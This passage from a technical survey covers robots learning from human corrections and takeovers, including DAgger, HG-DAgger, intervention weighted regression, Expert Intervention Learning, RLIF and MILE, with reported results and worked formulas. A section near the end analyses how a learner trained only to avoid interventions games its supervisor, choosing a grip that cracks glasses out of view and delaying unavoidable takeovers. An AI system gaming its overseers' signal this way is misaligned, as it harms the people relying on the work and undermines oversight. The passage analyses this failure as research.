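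This gets many comparisons out of one push, but it assumes that the correction is better than everything near it. If someone stopped lowering the mug once it was good enough, some of the random variations will be slightly lower than the correction, and the network will learn to score them worse even though the person would like them more. Similarly, if the person tilted the mug by accident, the software will treat variations with less tilt as mistakes.

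Mehta and Losey train three such networks on the same data and average their scores. The robot can also use disagreements between the networks to choose two trajectories to show the person, who then says which is better. Trajectory-optimization software finds the route with the highest score, so the robot doesn't have to learn by trial and error next to a person.

Fifteen people tested the method on a Franka arm. Five taught the arm to carry a cup close to the table, five taught it to keep away from the person, and five taught it to scoop with a cup and then pour. Each person gave two demonstrations, two corrections and two preferences, and teaching took about ten minutes. On every task, the method had lower regret than two of the three alternatives, which also learned without being given features. It had lower regret than all three when the arm had to keep away from the person. Because every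 participant gave all three kinds of input, the study doesn't show how well people could teach the network with corrections alone.

A second experiment, with simulated people and a real UR10 arm, shows the benefits and drawbacks of giving the robot no features. Each simulated person gave one demonstration and 19 corrections. Mehta and Losey compared the network with feature traces and with an update that adjusts the weights of given features. The table shows the network's final regret.

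| What the robot had at the start | Stay close to the table | Avoid the laptop | Keep the cup upright |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the features | Similar to both | Similar to the weight update, higher than feature traces | Higher than both |
| One feature missing | Similar to the weight update, lower than feature traces | Lower than both | Lower than both |
| No features | Lower than both | Lower than both | Lower than both |

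A correct list of features is useful. If the list is incomplete, the weight update treats every correction as evidence about the listed features, and the network usually does better than the update. The network even did better than feature traces, which used ten extra demonstrations for each missing feature.

This result seems to conflict with the evidence in favor of feature traces, but the two studies used different tests. Mehta and Losey measured regret on the task that the simulated person was teaching, while Bobu and colleagues also planned routes between random starting points and goals. A network can do well on the task it was taught and still have learned the wrong thing. In an example from Bobu and colleagues, a person demonstrates keeping a cup away from a laptop. A single demonstration would fit a preference for avoiding the laptop, but also one for keeping the cup upright or for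 curved routes in general. With a list of features, an engineer can at least see which weight changed.

### Asking a language model for features

A person who levels a cup could also say what was wrong. FLEX, the feature-editing method in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, starts from a typed correction such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model, GPT-4o in the experiments, checks whether the existing features cover the correction. If they don't, it names a new feature and writes the code to compute it. It may then broaden the feature from laptops to all electronics and remove features that seem irrelevant.

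The benefit of broadening and removing features appears over repeated corrections. In tests with a simulated arm, the researchers gave five corrections in a row, changing the objects on the table between corrections. FLEX found the right objective after one or two corrections and kept it. A method that could only add features got worse as it collected irrelevant ones. Letting the language model rewrite the feature list freely was unreliable. On a scale where 1 is the best possible behaviour, this approach scored 0.99 in one grid-world test but 0.64 in the simplest one, which only required adding a feature. FLEX scored at least 0.91 in all seven grid-world tests.

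Twelve people then typed their own corrections while watching a simulated arm. They thought FLEX understood their intentions better than the method that only added features (p = 0.006) and had fewer unintended consequences (p = 0.047). In advance, the researchers chose preferences such as keeping coffee away from electronics and a lit candle away from tissues. Most people would agree with these, so a language model can easily predict them.

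Giving a sentence takes the person much less effort than giving ten traces, but it lets the language model's assumptions into the objective. If someone worries about one laptop but doesn't mind the arm passing over an old phone, broadening the feature to all electronics would be a mistake. According to the paper, FLEX breaks down when preferences are personal or counterintuitive. FLEX also ignores information about weights, so "stay even further away from the laptop" adds nothing if the robot already has a feature for the laptop. It works from a text description of the scene, so that description has to mention the right objects and properties.

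Merker and colleagues' robot asks about features that vary widely between demonstrations. They also use a language model to judge which features people are likely to care about. Their method gives each feature its own β, since a person may pay close attention to the cup's angle and none to the laptop.

But the method assumes its list of candidates is complete. If nobody put the cup's angle on the list, the software has no values to compare, so the robot will never ask about it.

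## Imitation learning when a person takes over the controls

A robot that learns by behavioural cloning copies recorded behaviour without using a list of features, so nobody can leave a feature out. When its policy goes wrong and a person takes over the controls, the robot gets another recording to copy.

### Why copied policies drift

Suppose a network has learned from recordings to copy a person's commands to a robot arm, and in situations like those recorded it gives a wrong command once in a thousand steps. If the arm stayed in such situations, a 300-step task would contain 0.3 wrong commands on average. But one wrong command can take the arm somewhere the recordings don't cover. If every command after the first mistake is also wrong, the average rises to 41, or to 149 for a task twice as long.

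Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that if a policy errs with probability ε per step in the situations an expert visits, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. They saw this effect in the racing game Super Tux Kart, where a simple controller learned to steer by copying a human player. Extra laps of data did not keep the kart on the track, because the player's laps were nearly all alike and didn't show how to recover from a mistake.

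The quadratic bound comes from settings with discrete choices, and *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) argues that such results are a poor fit for continuous control. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that with continuous commands, such as those sent to a robot arm, errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task even if the controlled system is stable. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) puts the possible growth at 2^H over H steps. It also shows that errors grow more slowly if the policy commits to several actions at a time or chooses its actions from older observations.

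These are worst cases, and how much drift matters in practice is less clear. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) points out that methods that collect data while the robot acts may outperform cloning for reasons unrelated to task length. In the experiments in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), successive rounds of takeovers mainly fixed basic failures such as missed insertions.

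### Labelling the robot's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues address drift with DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which collects examples from the situations the robot reaches through its own actions. DAgger starts with a policy trained to copy an expert's demonstrations. The robot attempts the task using this policy, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action they would have taken. DAgger then adds these labels to all the earlier data, trains a new policy on the combined set, and repeats the process.

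After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before reaching obstacles, so the cloned controller often got stuck against them. DAgger's data included what to do when standing right next to an obstacle, so its controller learned to get unstuck.

After enough rounds, the final policy falls short of the expert by at most about uTε, a bound that grows with T instead of T². Here ε is the error rate in the situations the robot itself visits, and u is the largest drop in performance that one wrong action can cause if the expert acts from then on. This drop is small for a kart that can steer back to the middle of the track, but when an arm drops a mug, it may be as large as the loss from failing the rest of the task, which makes the guarantee no better than the one for cloning.

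Unlike a planning program, a person can't instantly label a situation with a command. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, calculate that a 30-second task with 20 commands a second would need 600 labels per attempt. The person also has to choose each command without seeing or feeling its effect.

Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, had ten people teach a robot to separate one object from a cluster. After 60 trajectories, policies trained with DAgger succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 60% for policies trained on ordinary demonstrations. People's labels were often inconsistent. Under the early policies, the robot also spent much of its time in parts of the workspace that a trained robot would never visit, so people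 were labelling complicated recoveries that a trained robot would not need. In simulations with a perfect expert, DAgger had a clear advantage over demonstrations for simple linear policies, but the advantage disappeared for policies flexible enough to copy the expert closely.

DAgger can also execute the expert's command with probability β at each step and the policy's command otherwise, usually lowering β from round to round. Kelly and colleagues argue that this is uncomfortable for a human driver. The car responds to the steering wheel at one moment and not the next, which feels like lag, and people change how they steer in response. Pilots who know they have only partial control of an aircraft similarly tend to overcorrect.

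### HG-DAgger

In Kelly and colleagues' HG-DAgger, where HG stands for human-gated, the person decides who has control. At time t in round i, the car follows the command

$$a_t = \begin{cases} \pi_H(x_t) & \text{if } g(x_t)=1 \\ \pi_N(o_t) & \text{if } g(x_t)=0 \end{cases}$$

Here π_H is the person's way of driving and π_N is the current learned policy. The gate g is 1 from the moment the person judges the situation unsafe until they hand control back, and 0 the rest of the time. The person responds to the full state of the world, x, while the policy receives only an observation of it, o. The new data from the round are

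$$\mathcal{D}_i = \{(o_t,\, \pi_H(x_t)) : g(x_t)=1\}$$

The software adds these pairs to the existing data, which began with ordinary demonstrations, and trains the next policy on all of it. The person can feel how the car responds to each recorded action, unlike someone labelling for DAgger.

The method also learns when to distrust the policy. The policy consists of several neural networks trained on the same task, and the software measures how much their outputs disagree. It calculates the variance of each output, such as steering and speed, and combines these into a single number called doubt:

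$$d(o_t) = \lVert \operatorname{diag}(C_t) \rVert_2$$

C is the covariance matrix of the networks' outputs, and its diagonal holds the variances. If the variance is 0.03 for steering and 0.04 for speed, the doubt is 0.05. Doubt tends to be high in situations that are rare in the training data.

The software records the doubt each time the person takes over. The threshold τ is the average of the last quarter of these records, so after eight takeovers it would be the average of the last two. The late takeovers matter most because they happened under the policies most like the final one. Kelly and colleagues used τ only to assess the finished policy and left its use as an automatic gate to future work.

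### The driving experiments

The task was to weave between parked cars on a two-lane road. The policy received seven numbers: the car's distance from the median, its orientation and speed, its distances from the two edges of its lane, and the distance to the next parked car in each lane. All three methods started from a policy trained on 10,000 labels. Each then added five rounds of 2,000 labels, except that HG-DAgger's last round was shorter because the policy no longer needed enough takeovers to produce 2,000 labels.

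In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger and behavioral cloning. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds. By the fifth round β had fallen to 0.44, so the policy was issuing more than half of the commands. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the apparent lag had begun to degrade the driver's labels.

They also tested the threshold τ in simulation by starting the car in situations where doubt was above or below it. The policy collided about once every 1,650 metres when it started below τ and once every 133 metres when it started above. It also left the road 20 times less often when it started below. A threshold that nobody had set by hand therefore separated safer starting points from more dangerous ones.

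The researchers then trained policies on a real car with simulated obstacles, while a safety driver monitored it.

| Method | Collisions | Road departures |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 1 | 6 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 |

HG-DAgger's steering was also 21% closer to the human driver's than DAgger's, on a measure that compares how often each steering angle occurs. Kelly and colleagues warn that the small amount of data limits the statistical significance of these results, and treat the results mainly as a reason for further tests. The published rates imply that the cloned policy and the DAgger policy each drove only about a kilometre, so one chance event could have erased the difference between DAgger and HG-DAgger.

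### What the policy learns from a takeover

HG-DAgger's data set pairs observations with the person's actions. It doesn't record why the person took over or whether the robot had been acting well before then, because the method discards the robot's actions. The moment of the takeover is evidence about those actions, but HG-DAgger uses it only to set τ.

In the coffee example, someone who takes the joystick and lowers the mug adds camera images paired with downward commands to the training data. The data would look the same if they had lowered it to avoid a lamp. Retraining makes downward commands more likely in response to similar images. This corrects the behaviour in those situations, but the change may not carry over to another kitchen.

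The difference between x and o can also make the policy average over situations it can't tell apart. Suppose a driver hears a siren and stops, but the policy's seven inputs don't include sound. The data then contain nearly identical inputs paired with different speeds. If one record in ten shows a stop and the others show 5 metres per second, a network that minimizes squared error will learn to drive at 4.5 metres per second for all of these inputs, so it won't stop for sirens and will be slightly too slow when there are none. More takeovers of the same kind would only make the average more precise. Collecting data only during takeovers can make this worse, because people often take over for unusual reasons and the method doesn't record the ordinary driving in between.

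*To Distill or Decide?* (2025) links this gap to drift. In simulated tasks where the expert had more information than the policy copying it, cloning fell further behind as the task got longer, while DAgger's shortfall depended less on length. Earlier experiments on similar tasks had found that length had little effect when the policy could match the expert. This suggests that a mismatch between policy and expert may contribute more to drift than a shortage of data does.

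A person also remembers things that are no longer visible. In the experiments in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, drift had a less noticeable effect when the expert's actions depended on more than the current state. Takeovers add examples of recovery, but they don't give the policy information that is missing from its inputs.

### Keeping the robot's own actions

Driving leaves some room for error, since many steering angles keep a car on the road. Inserting a pod into a coffee machine needs a precise series of movements, and Mandlekar and colleagues call such parts of a task bottlenecks. People tend to take over just before a bottleneck and hand control back after it. A new policy trained only on demonstrations and takeovers may approach the bottleneck quite differently from the old one and arrive in a position where nobody has shown it what to do.

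Their method, intervention weighted regression, therefore keeps the robot's own actions as training data and gives extra weight to the person's. Each training step uses equal numbers of samples from the takeovers (I) and from the rest of the data (R), and minimizes

$$\lVert \pi(s_I) - a_I \rVert^2 + \lVert \pi(s_R) - a_R \rVert^2$$

If the data contain 1,000 samples from takeovers and 9,000 others, each takeover sample counts nine times as much as any other sample. The first term trains the policy to get through the bottleneck, and the second keeps the rest of its behaviour close to what it was, so that it still reaches the situations where the person helped.

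Mandlekar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated arm that people controlled remotely by moving a smartphone. One operator taught it to thread a rod through a ring, and three operators taught it to load a coffee machine. Each started with 30 demonstrations. The intervention methods then received data from three rounds of takeovers, while a comparison policy received about the same amount of new data from complete demonstrations.

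| Training data and method | Threading | Coffee machine |
|---|---|---|
| Initial demonstrations only | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| More complete demonstrations | 76.7% | 64.9% |
| Takeovers, HG-DAgger | 75.3% | 69.6% |
| Takeovers, intervention weighted regression | 87.3% | 87.5% |

On threading, keeping the robot's actions without rebalancing the data gave only 74.7%, so the extra weight on takeovers was needed. When both methods were trained on the data collected for HG-DAgger, the weighted method still reached 87.3% on threading and 85.6% on the coffee machine, so its advantage didn't come from better takeovers. All these percentages come from the best saved version of each policy, which makes every method look somewhat better than it would in use.

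The second term trains the policy to repeat everything the robot did, including the mistakes that led to a takeover. This did little harm in simulation, where the starting policies already succeeded more than half the time. But Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BlenDAgger*, found that including the robot's own actions made their policies worse on real arms, probably because those actions were of lower quality. The team used the original demonstrations for that half of the data instead.

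### Letting the robot ask for help

In all these methods the person has to watch the robot constantly, which becomes impractical with several robots, so robot-gated methods let the software decide when to hand over control. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) requests help when a situation is unfamiliar or when the robot's estimated chance of finishing the task is low, and sets both thresholds from the share of time the person is willing to help. A fixed measure of unfamiliarity can keep triggering requests for help with things the robot has already learned. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) instead trains a network to predict where the robot's action would differ from the expert's, so requests become rarer as the policy improves. With the same 2,000 steps of expert attention in a driving simulator,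 this method succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 58% for ThriftyDAgger and 61% for HG-DAgger, but the experts were trained neural networks, not people. *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) uses a general-purpose model to estimate progress from camera images and a written instruction, and hands over control when progress drops sharply or stalls. On four real tasks with human operators, two rounds of training raised success from 65% to 80%, 20% to 40%, 35% to 45% and 75% to 90%. This gate needs no adjustment when the policy changes, but it reacts only once something has started to go wrong, which is too late to prevent errors such as spilling coffee. All three methods change when the person helps, but the policy still learns by copying what the person did.

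### Correcting a policy without switching it off

A takeover also disturbs the robot when control passes to the person. If the arm is pressing on something, the person can't instantly reproduce the same force, so the recording begins with an unintended jolt. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Compliant Residual DAgger*, avoid this by leaving the policy running. The person pushes on a handle at the end of the arm, and the arm gives way by about a centimetre for every 10 newtons. They can feel the motion the policy is commanding and how large their correction is. The person's force acts alongside the robot's own control, as in the objective-learning methods of Losey and colleagues, but the software learns to reproduce the correction without inferring why the person made it.

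The software leaves the original policy unchanged and trains a small second network on about 50 corrected attempts. This network outputs a change to add to the original policy's movement and the force the arm should expect from contact. The force matters because a recorded position doesn't fully describe a push. If someone leans on the arm to press a book against a shelf, the arm will press less hard when it later moves to the same position without them.

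The researchers tested the method on standing up books that lay flat on a shelf and on fitting a belt around two pulleys, with 20 trials per condition. Success rose from 40% to 100% on the books and from 20% to 70% on the belt. When the same kind of network learned from takeovers made with the same handle, its success rates on the two tasks were 45 and 30 percentage points lower, and it sometimes made large, jerky movements. This is good evidence that the way people give corrections affects what a policy learns from them.

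Force sensing also let the policy perceive more of what the person could. In the last stage of the book task, the success rate of a version without force information fell from 70% to 35%, while the full version had no failures at that stage. Retraining the original policy on the old and new data together changed its success rate very little, and fine-tuning it on the corrections alone made it worse. Xu and colleagues recommend their method only when the original policy already succeeds at least 10% to 20% of the time.

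The second network copies the whole correction, so if someone always tips the gripper by accident while lowering it, the network will still learn both motions.

Smith and colleagues blend commands in software, so the person can use an ordinary hand controller. During a correction, the arm executes

$$a = (1-\alpha)\,a_h + \alpha\,a_r$$

where a_h is the person's command and a_r is the policy's. The share α changes continuously, unlike DAgger's switching between one command and the other. The policy keeps a larger share when its command points in the same direction as the person's and when the situation resembles its training data. The person gains control by pushing harder. The software calculates α separately for horizontal movement, vertical movement and rotation, then smooths it over time.

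For example, if the policy is fully confident and the person pushes in the same direction at 30% of full strength, the formula gives the policy 78% of the control. If the person pushes at right angles to the policy's direction, or at full strength, they get almost complete control.

Two of the researchers trained real robot arms with this method and with HG-DAgger, using five rounds of 15 attempts for each method. Blending reached 50% success at scooping almonds into a bag, compared with 15% for HG-DAgger, and 70% at putting a can in a cupboard, compared with 40%. Its advantage was smaller on two long simulated tasks (27% compared with 19%, and 12% compared with 5%). On a simple simulated task, both methods levelled off at about 90%. With blending, the arm's commands changed less abruptly when corrections began and ended, and the corrected movements stayed closer to the training data, which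 may explain the gains.

Most of the benefit seems to come from blending rather than from the particular formula. After three rounds on a simulated coffee task, HG-DAgger succeeded 5% of the time, a constant half-and-half blend 15%, and the full method 27%. The formula also made the arm easier to control. With it, the arm typically took 0.2 seconds to follow the person's command closely, compared with 1.15 seconds for the constant blend.

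Fourteen people with little robot experience also finished tasks faster and spent less time correcting with the blended method, but they didn't find it smoother or less work. Their data improved policies much less than the researchers' data did. HG-DAgger trained on the novices' takeovers never completed the whole almond task.

The blended command is also the training label, so part of each label comes from the policy that needed correcting. Suppose the policy is lowering a mug at full speed and the person gently signals that it should go down at 30% of that speed. Both commands point down, so the policy keeps its 78% share and the mug descends at 84% of full speed. The person would have to push upwards to slow it enough. When Smith and colleagues executed the blend but trained only on the person's part, the policies did worse in all three rounds. In that test, keeping the policy's part in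 the labels helped more than it hurt.

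## Using the moment of intervention as a training signal

HG-DAgger learns only from what a person does during a takeover. Other methods also learn from when the person steps in. They assume that the robot's behaviour just before an intervention was bad, and that the rest was good enough because the person let it continue.

### Sorting a recording into three groups

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues introduced Expert Intervention Learning in *Learning from Interventions* (2020) and extended it in *Expert Intervention Learning* (2021). They assume that the supervisor has a set of acceptable situations and actions in mind. While the robot stays inside this set, the supervisor doesn't interfere, even if they would have acted differently. As soon as the robot leaves it, the supervisor takes over and brings it back.

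The robot chooses the action a with the highest score Q(s, a) in its current situation s. Q only has to rank actions and separate acceptable ones from bad ones; it doesn't estimate future reward as a critic does. Spencer and colleagues write Q as a cost, so the signs in the table are reversed from theirs. They set B, the threshold between acceptable and bad actions, to zero.

| Group | Steps it contains | Constraint | Loss when a step violates it |
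|---|---|---|---|
| Good enough | The robot's steps, except those just before a takeover | Q(s, a) ≥ B | max(0, B − Q(s, a)) |
| Bad | The robot's last steps before a takeover | Q(s, a) < B | max(0, Q(s, a) − B) |
| Intervention | The person's steps | Q(s, a) > Q(s, a′) for every other action a′ | Sum over a′ of max(0, Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)) |

Suppose a robot arm carries a mug for 100 steps before a person takes over for 20. If the designer blames the last 15 steps before a takeover, the recording contains 85 good-enough steps, 15 bad ones and 20 intervention steps. HG-DAgger would train on only the 20 intervention steps. The designer can also put the person's first few steps in the bad group, because the best available action in a bad situation may still score below B.

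Training minimizes the losses from the first two groups plus λ times the loss from the third. Spencer and colleagues used λ = 1. A very large λ would make the method equivalent to HG-DAgger. As written, the total loss is also zero if every action scores exactly B, so training needs something else, such as a small margin, to rule out that useless solution.

The first two groups of constraints matter because a robot can copy recoveries perfectly and still get into trouble every time. In an example from Spencer and colleagues, a robot can go left into trouble or right to safety. The supervisor takes over only after a left turn, so the intervention data show how to get out of trouble but contain nothing about the turn. A policy that always turns left and then recovers has no imitation error, but the first two groups penalize it because the left turn comes just before a takeover.

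Like DAgger, the method has a guarantee for the situations the robot itself reaches. The guarantee also covers a version that uses only the first two groups, so a robot could learn from a supervisor who has an emergency stop button and never demonstrates anything.

### Tests on a small car

Spencer and colleagues taught a one-tenth-scale car to drive along a hallway and around a corner. The car's score was a weighted sum of features such as its distance to the nearest obstacle and how sharply it turned, so training changed the weights, as a push does in the objective-learning methods. They trained the car separately on the hallway and the corner, and didn't test whether the weights from one worked in the other.

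In simulation, the method needed fewer samples than HG-DAgger, DAgger or behavioural cloning to reach a given performance. It worked best with a moderately strict supervisor. A very strict one prevented the car from making mistakes it could learn from, and a very lenient one gave it almost no feedback.

The results were more mixed when a human supervised the real car on the corner. The table shows how many samples each method needed before the car consistently avoided collisions, and how jerky its steering was at the end of training.

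| Method | Samples from the person | Total samples | Jerkiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | More than 1,680 | More than 1,680 | 0.0090 |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 |

HG-DAgger needed half as many samples as the other method to avoid collisions, so the other method's advantage in sample efficiency didn't carry over from simulation. But HG-DAgger's car kept weaving, probably because its training data consisted largely of abrupt recoveries. The good-enough group also contains ordinary smooth driving, which would explain why the other method's car steered more like a person.

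The supervisor in that experiment was told to step in as consistently as possible. Spencer and colleagues also tested a less consistent supervisor in a racing game, where a trained neural network acted as the expert and decided when to take over. The network often gave very different scores to similar situations, so some bad steps ended up in the good-enough group and some good ones in the bad group. Expert Intervention Learning and HG-DAgger learned fastest at first but then stopped improving. Spencer and colleagues suggest that a novice supervisor might have a similar effect.

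### Penalizing the step before a takeover

Expert Intervention Learning still trains the robot to copy recoveries, which is a drawback if the person recovers badly. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. Copying the driver would teach the car to brake hard at the last moment instead of avoiding the situation.

Their method gives a reward of −1 to the step just before an intervention and 0 to all other steps, then trains the robot with reinforcement learning. The algorithm must be off-policy, which means that it can learn from actions the current policy did not choose. It can then use the person's actions as examples of what happens when someone acts that way, without treating them as correct answers. For each recorded step, a critic moves its estimate towards

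$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')$$

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next situation, a′ is the action the current policy would choose there, and γ is the discount factor, a number slightly below 1. If a step always leads to a takeover, its estimate approaches −1. The estimate for the step before it approaches −γ, the one before that −γ², and so on. The policy then shifts towards actions with higher estimates.

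Luo and colleagues argue for using the timing of interventions as a signal because mistakes are often easier to detect than to correct well. For example, someone who can't insert a plug with a remote-controlled arm can still see the arm miss the socket. Their theory therefore separates the person's judgment from their skill. The person controls the robot with one policy, π_exp, but may judge its actions by the standard of a better one, π_ref. They intervene with probability β > 1/2 when the robot's action is worse than that standard by more than δ, and with probability 1 − β otherwise. The theory also assumes that the person's own actions would not trigger interventions.

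If V is the expected total reward on the real task and V* is the best possible value, a policy π that earns the most intervention reward satisfies

$$V^* - V^{\pi} \le \min\{V^* - V^{\text{ref}},\; V^* - V^{\text{exp}}\} + \frac{\delta\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

where ε measures how often the robot's actions differ from those of the two reference policies. The matching bound for DAgger contains only V* − V^exp in place of the minimum, because DAgger learns from the person's actions.

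Suppose the best possible value is 100, the person's standard has a value of 95, and their own control of the robot has a value of 60. With δ = 0.1, ε = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the last term is 5. The robot can then fall at most 10 short of the best possible value when it learns from the person's judgment, and at most 45 short with DAgger. These are worst-case limits, so they don't show which method will do better on a particular task. The result also requires the person to respond to each bad action as it happens.

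### How much depends on the judge

Luo and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks: turning a pen with a robotic hand, walking and hopping. A simulated expert decided when to step in by comparing the value of its own action with that of the robot's action. The table compares the strongest and weakest experts on each task. The pen scores are success rates in percent, and the walking and hopping scores are scaled so that 100 equals a reference expert's performance.

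| Task and expert level | RLIF, value-based takeovers | RLIF, random takeovers | Best DAgger variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pen, 90% | 88.5 | 42.9 | 79.1 |
| Pen, 10% | 64.0 | 28.3 | 28.5 |
| Walking, 110% | 109.0 | 106.5 | 112.7 |
| Walking, 20% | 102.9 | 19.1 | 20.1 |
| Hopping, 110% | 109.2 | 93.8 | 86.9 |
| Hopping, 15% | 108.0 | 75.1 | 25.2 |

Luo and colleagues report an average advantage of two to three times over the best DAgger variants. Their published averages for each task show a smaller advantage, between 1.4 and 2.1 times, over the best variant on that task. The advantage is largest with weak experts, as the theory predicts, and disappears on the walking task with the strongest expert.

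When takeovers were random, the penalties no longer contained information about the robot's mistakes. The average score fell from 77.8 to 35.1 on the pen task, from 103.8 to 67.1 on walking and from 108.5 to 90.9 on hopping. The hopping score may have stayed high because the training data began with 50 trajectories from an expert data set, all with rewards of zero. The critic could have learned from these that expert-like actions rarely lead to penalties.

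The weak experts in the main test also had very good judgment, because the values they used to decide when to step in came from a policy at the 110% level. Luo and colleagues then varied this judgment on the walking task. When the weakest expert made the corrections, the robot scored 102.9 with the best judge, 66.8 with a 60% judge and 33.6 with a 10% judge. So the robot can do much better than the person who corrects it, but only if that person knows when something is going wrong.

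The method also worked with a human operator on a real arm. After six rounds of training, which took 20 minutes, it inserted a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres in all 20 test trials. After seven rounds on a cloth-unfolding task, it succeeded 95% of the time. People can evidently give useful timing signals on short tasks where mistakes are easy to see.

### Modelling the decision to step in

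A penalty of −1 is the same for every takeover. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, instead model why a person steps in, and train a policy that would explain both the takeovers and the periods when the person doesn't step in. In their example, a robot moves quickly towards a jar at the edge of a counter. A person is more likely to step in if they expect the robot to hit the jar, and if the jar is glass rather than plastic.

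The person has to decide before seeing the robot's next action, so they rely on a mental model of it, π̂. If π_h is the way the person would act, the probability of an intervention is

$$P(\text{intervene} \mid s) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_h}\Big[\Phi\big(Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\hat{\pi}}[Q(s,a')] - c\big)\Big]$$

Here Q is the value of an action, c is the effort of taking over, and Φ converts a number into a probability using the normal bell curve. If the person's action is worth two units more than what they expect from the robot and c is 1, they step in with probability Φ(1), or 84%. If it is worth only half a unit more, the probability is 31%. If c rises to 3, the probability is only 16% even with an advantage of two units.

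Korkmaz and Bıyık avoid needing to know Q by assuming that people choose actions by the same kind of exponential model used earlier for pushes. Under this assumption, the difference in value between two actions equals the difference in the logarithms of their probabilities under π_h. The software can therefore train one neural network to act as the person would and another to represent the mental model. The training loss gives equal weight to predicting when the person steps in and what they do then. After training, only the first network controls the robot.

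When the person doesn't intervene, then, it is evidence that they wouldn't have done much better than they expected the robot to do. This conclusion is weaker than saying the robot's action was right, but it still depends on c, which the designer sets and which doesn't rise as the person tires.

With data from only 15 attempts on each of four simulated tasks, this method did best on two and tied with other methods on the other two. RLIF was unreliable with so little data, except on peg insertion, where it tied. But the simulated people intervened according to the same model the method uses to interpret interventions, which gave it an advantage. On a real arm with a human supervisor, the method reached 80% success at putting a block through a tight hole after four rounds of three attempts each, while imitation methods improved little.

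In a study with ten people, the model predicted takeovers better than a plain neural network and better than always predicting that nobody would step in. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that it considers only the immediate situation, although people often wait to see whether the robot will recover. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) found that people tend to step in when progress stalls, which conflicts with the timing assumptions of both MILE and RLIF.

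### When being left alone isn't the goal

A robot trained only on RLIF's penalties has the objective of avoiding intervention. That objective matches the task only if people step in because of real errors and notice the errors that matter.

Suppose a robot packs glasses into a box. A hard grip cracks one glass in ten, always on the side facing away from the supervisor. The movement looks normal, so the supervisor doesn't intervene and the robot gets a reward of 0, the same as for good work. A gentle grip never cracks a glass, but one glass in twenty begins to slip and the supervisor takes over. Ignoring discounting, the expected reward is −0.05 for the gentle grip and 0 for the hard grip, so the algorithm will teach the robot to use the hard grip. Expert Intervention Learning would also put the hard grip in the good-enough group, and MILE would treat the lack of intervention as evidence that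 the hard grip is good.

A separate reward for finishing the task can help. *GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives +10 for success and −1 for the step before an intervention. If a final inspection finds every crack and the supervisor saves every slipping glass, the gentle grip earns 9.95 on average and the hard grip earns 9. But an engineer has to build an inspection that detects what the supervisor missed, and RLIF was supposed to avoid that kind of work.

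An operator may also hold back because the training procedure requires it. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) found that the timing of takeovers strongly affected learning, and it set rules for the operator. After helping with the first three to five attempts, the operator lets the robot explore until time runs out, even if it has gone badly off course. The operator gives another full demonstration only after five failures in a row. Under these rules, a method that treats the absence of intervention as approval would count serious mistakes as acceptable behavior.

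Late takeovers cause a different problem, which is that harmless steps can receive larger penalties than the mistake that led to the takeover. Suppose a robot makes a mistake that leads inevitably to a takeover 20 steps later, and the discount factor is 0.95. The step just before the takeover receives the full penalty of −1, the mistake receives only −0.95²⁰, or about −0.36, and the harmless steps in between receive penalties between these two values.

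With enough data, the robot can still learn to avoid the mistake, because −0.36 is worse than 0. But the weaker signal is easier to lose among errors in the critic's estimates. It also distorts comparisons between mistakes, since a serious error that the supervisor notices after 20 steps is penalized about a third as heavily as a trivial one noticed immediately. The robot can also reduce a penalty by delaying an unavoidable takeover. A higher discount factor helps. Luo and colleagues used 0.99, which preserves 82% of the penalty over 20 steps, or two seconds at their real robot's ten steps per second.

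The same delay does more harm in Expert Intervention Learning if the designer blames only the last 15 steps before the intervention, as Spencer and colleagues did. A mistake made earlier than that falls in the good-enough group, so the robot learns that it was acceptable. They chose 15 steps because their car planned that far ahead, and they considered this much longer than the supervisor's reaction time.

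*Res-HIL* (2026) describes a reward that penalizes several steps before a takeover, with the largest penalty on the last one. It also limits how many takeovers per attempt can be penalized, so that the penalties don't outweigh the reward for success. In the paper's illustration, the penalty covers three steps, so the critic would still have to propagate it back to an error made 20 steps earlier.

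Zhang and colleagues instead address the inconsistency of the signal. When they showed two operators the same videos of robot failures several times, each operator often chose different moments to step in from one viewing to the next. Their critic therefore estimates a range of possible total rewards for each action, including the bad outcomes that an average would hide. The robot compares several actions and picks the one whose worse outcomes are least bad. This worked better than RLIF on difficult simulated tasks and on two real ones. RLIF did poorly at inserting a USB plug, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that a blocked view and the precision of the task made takeovers late or inaccurate. But their method also steers the robot away from anything that might trigger a takeover, so it still depends on people objecting to the right things.

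### Learners that interruptions do not shape

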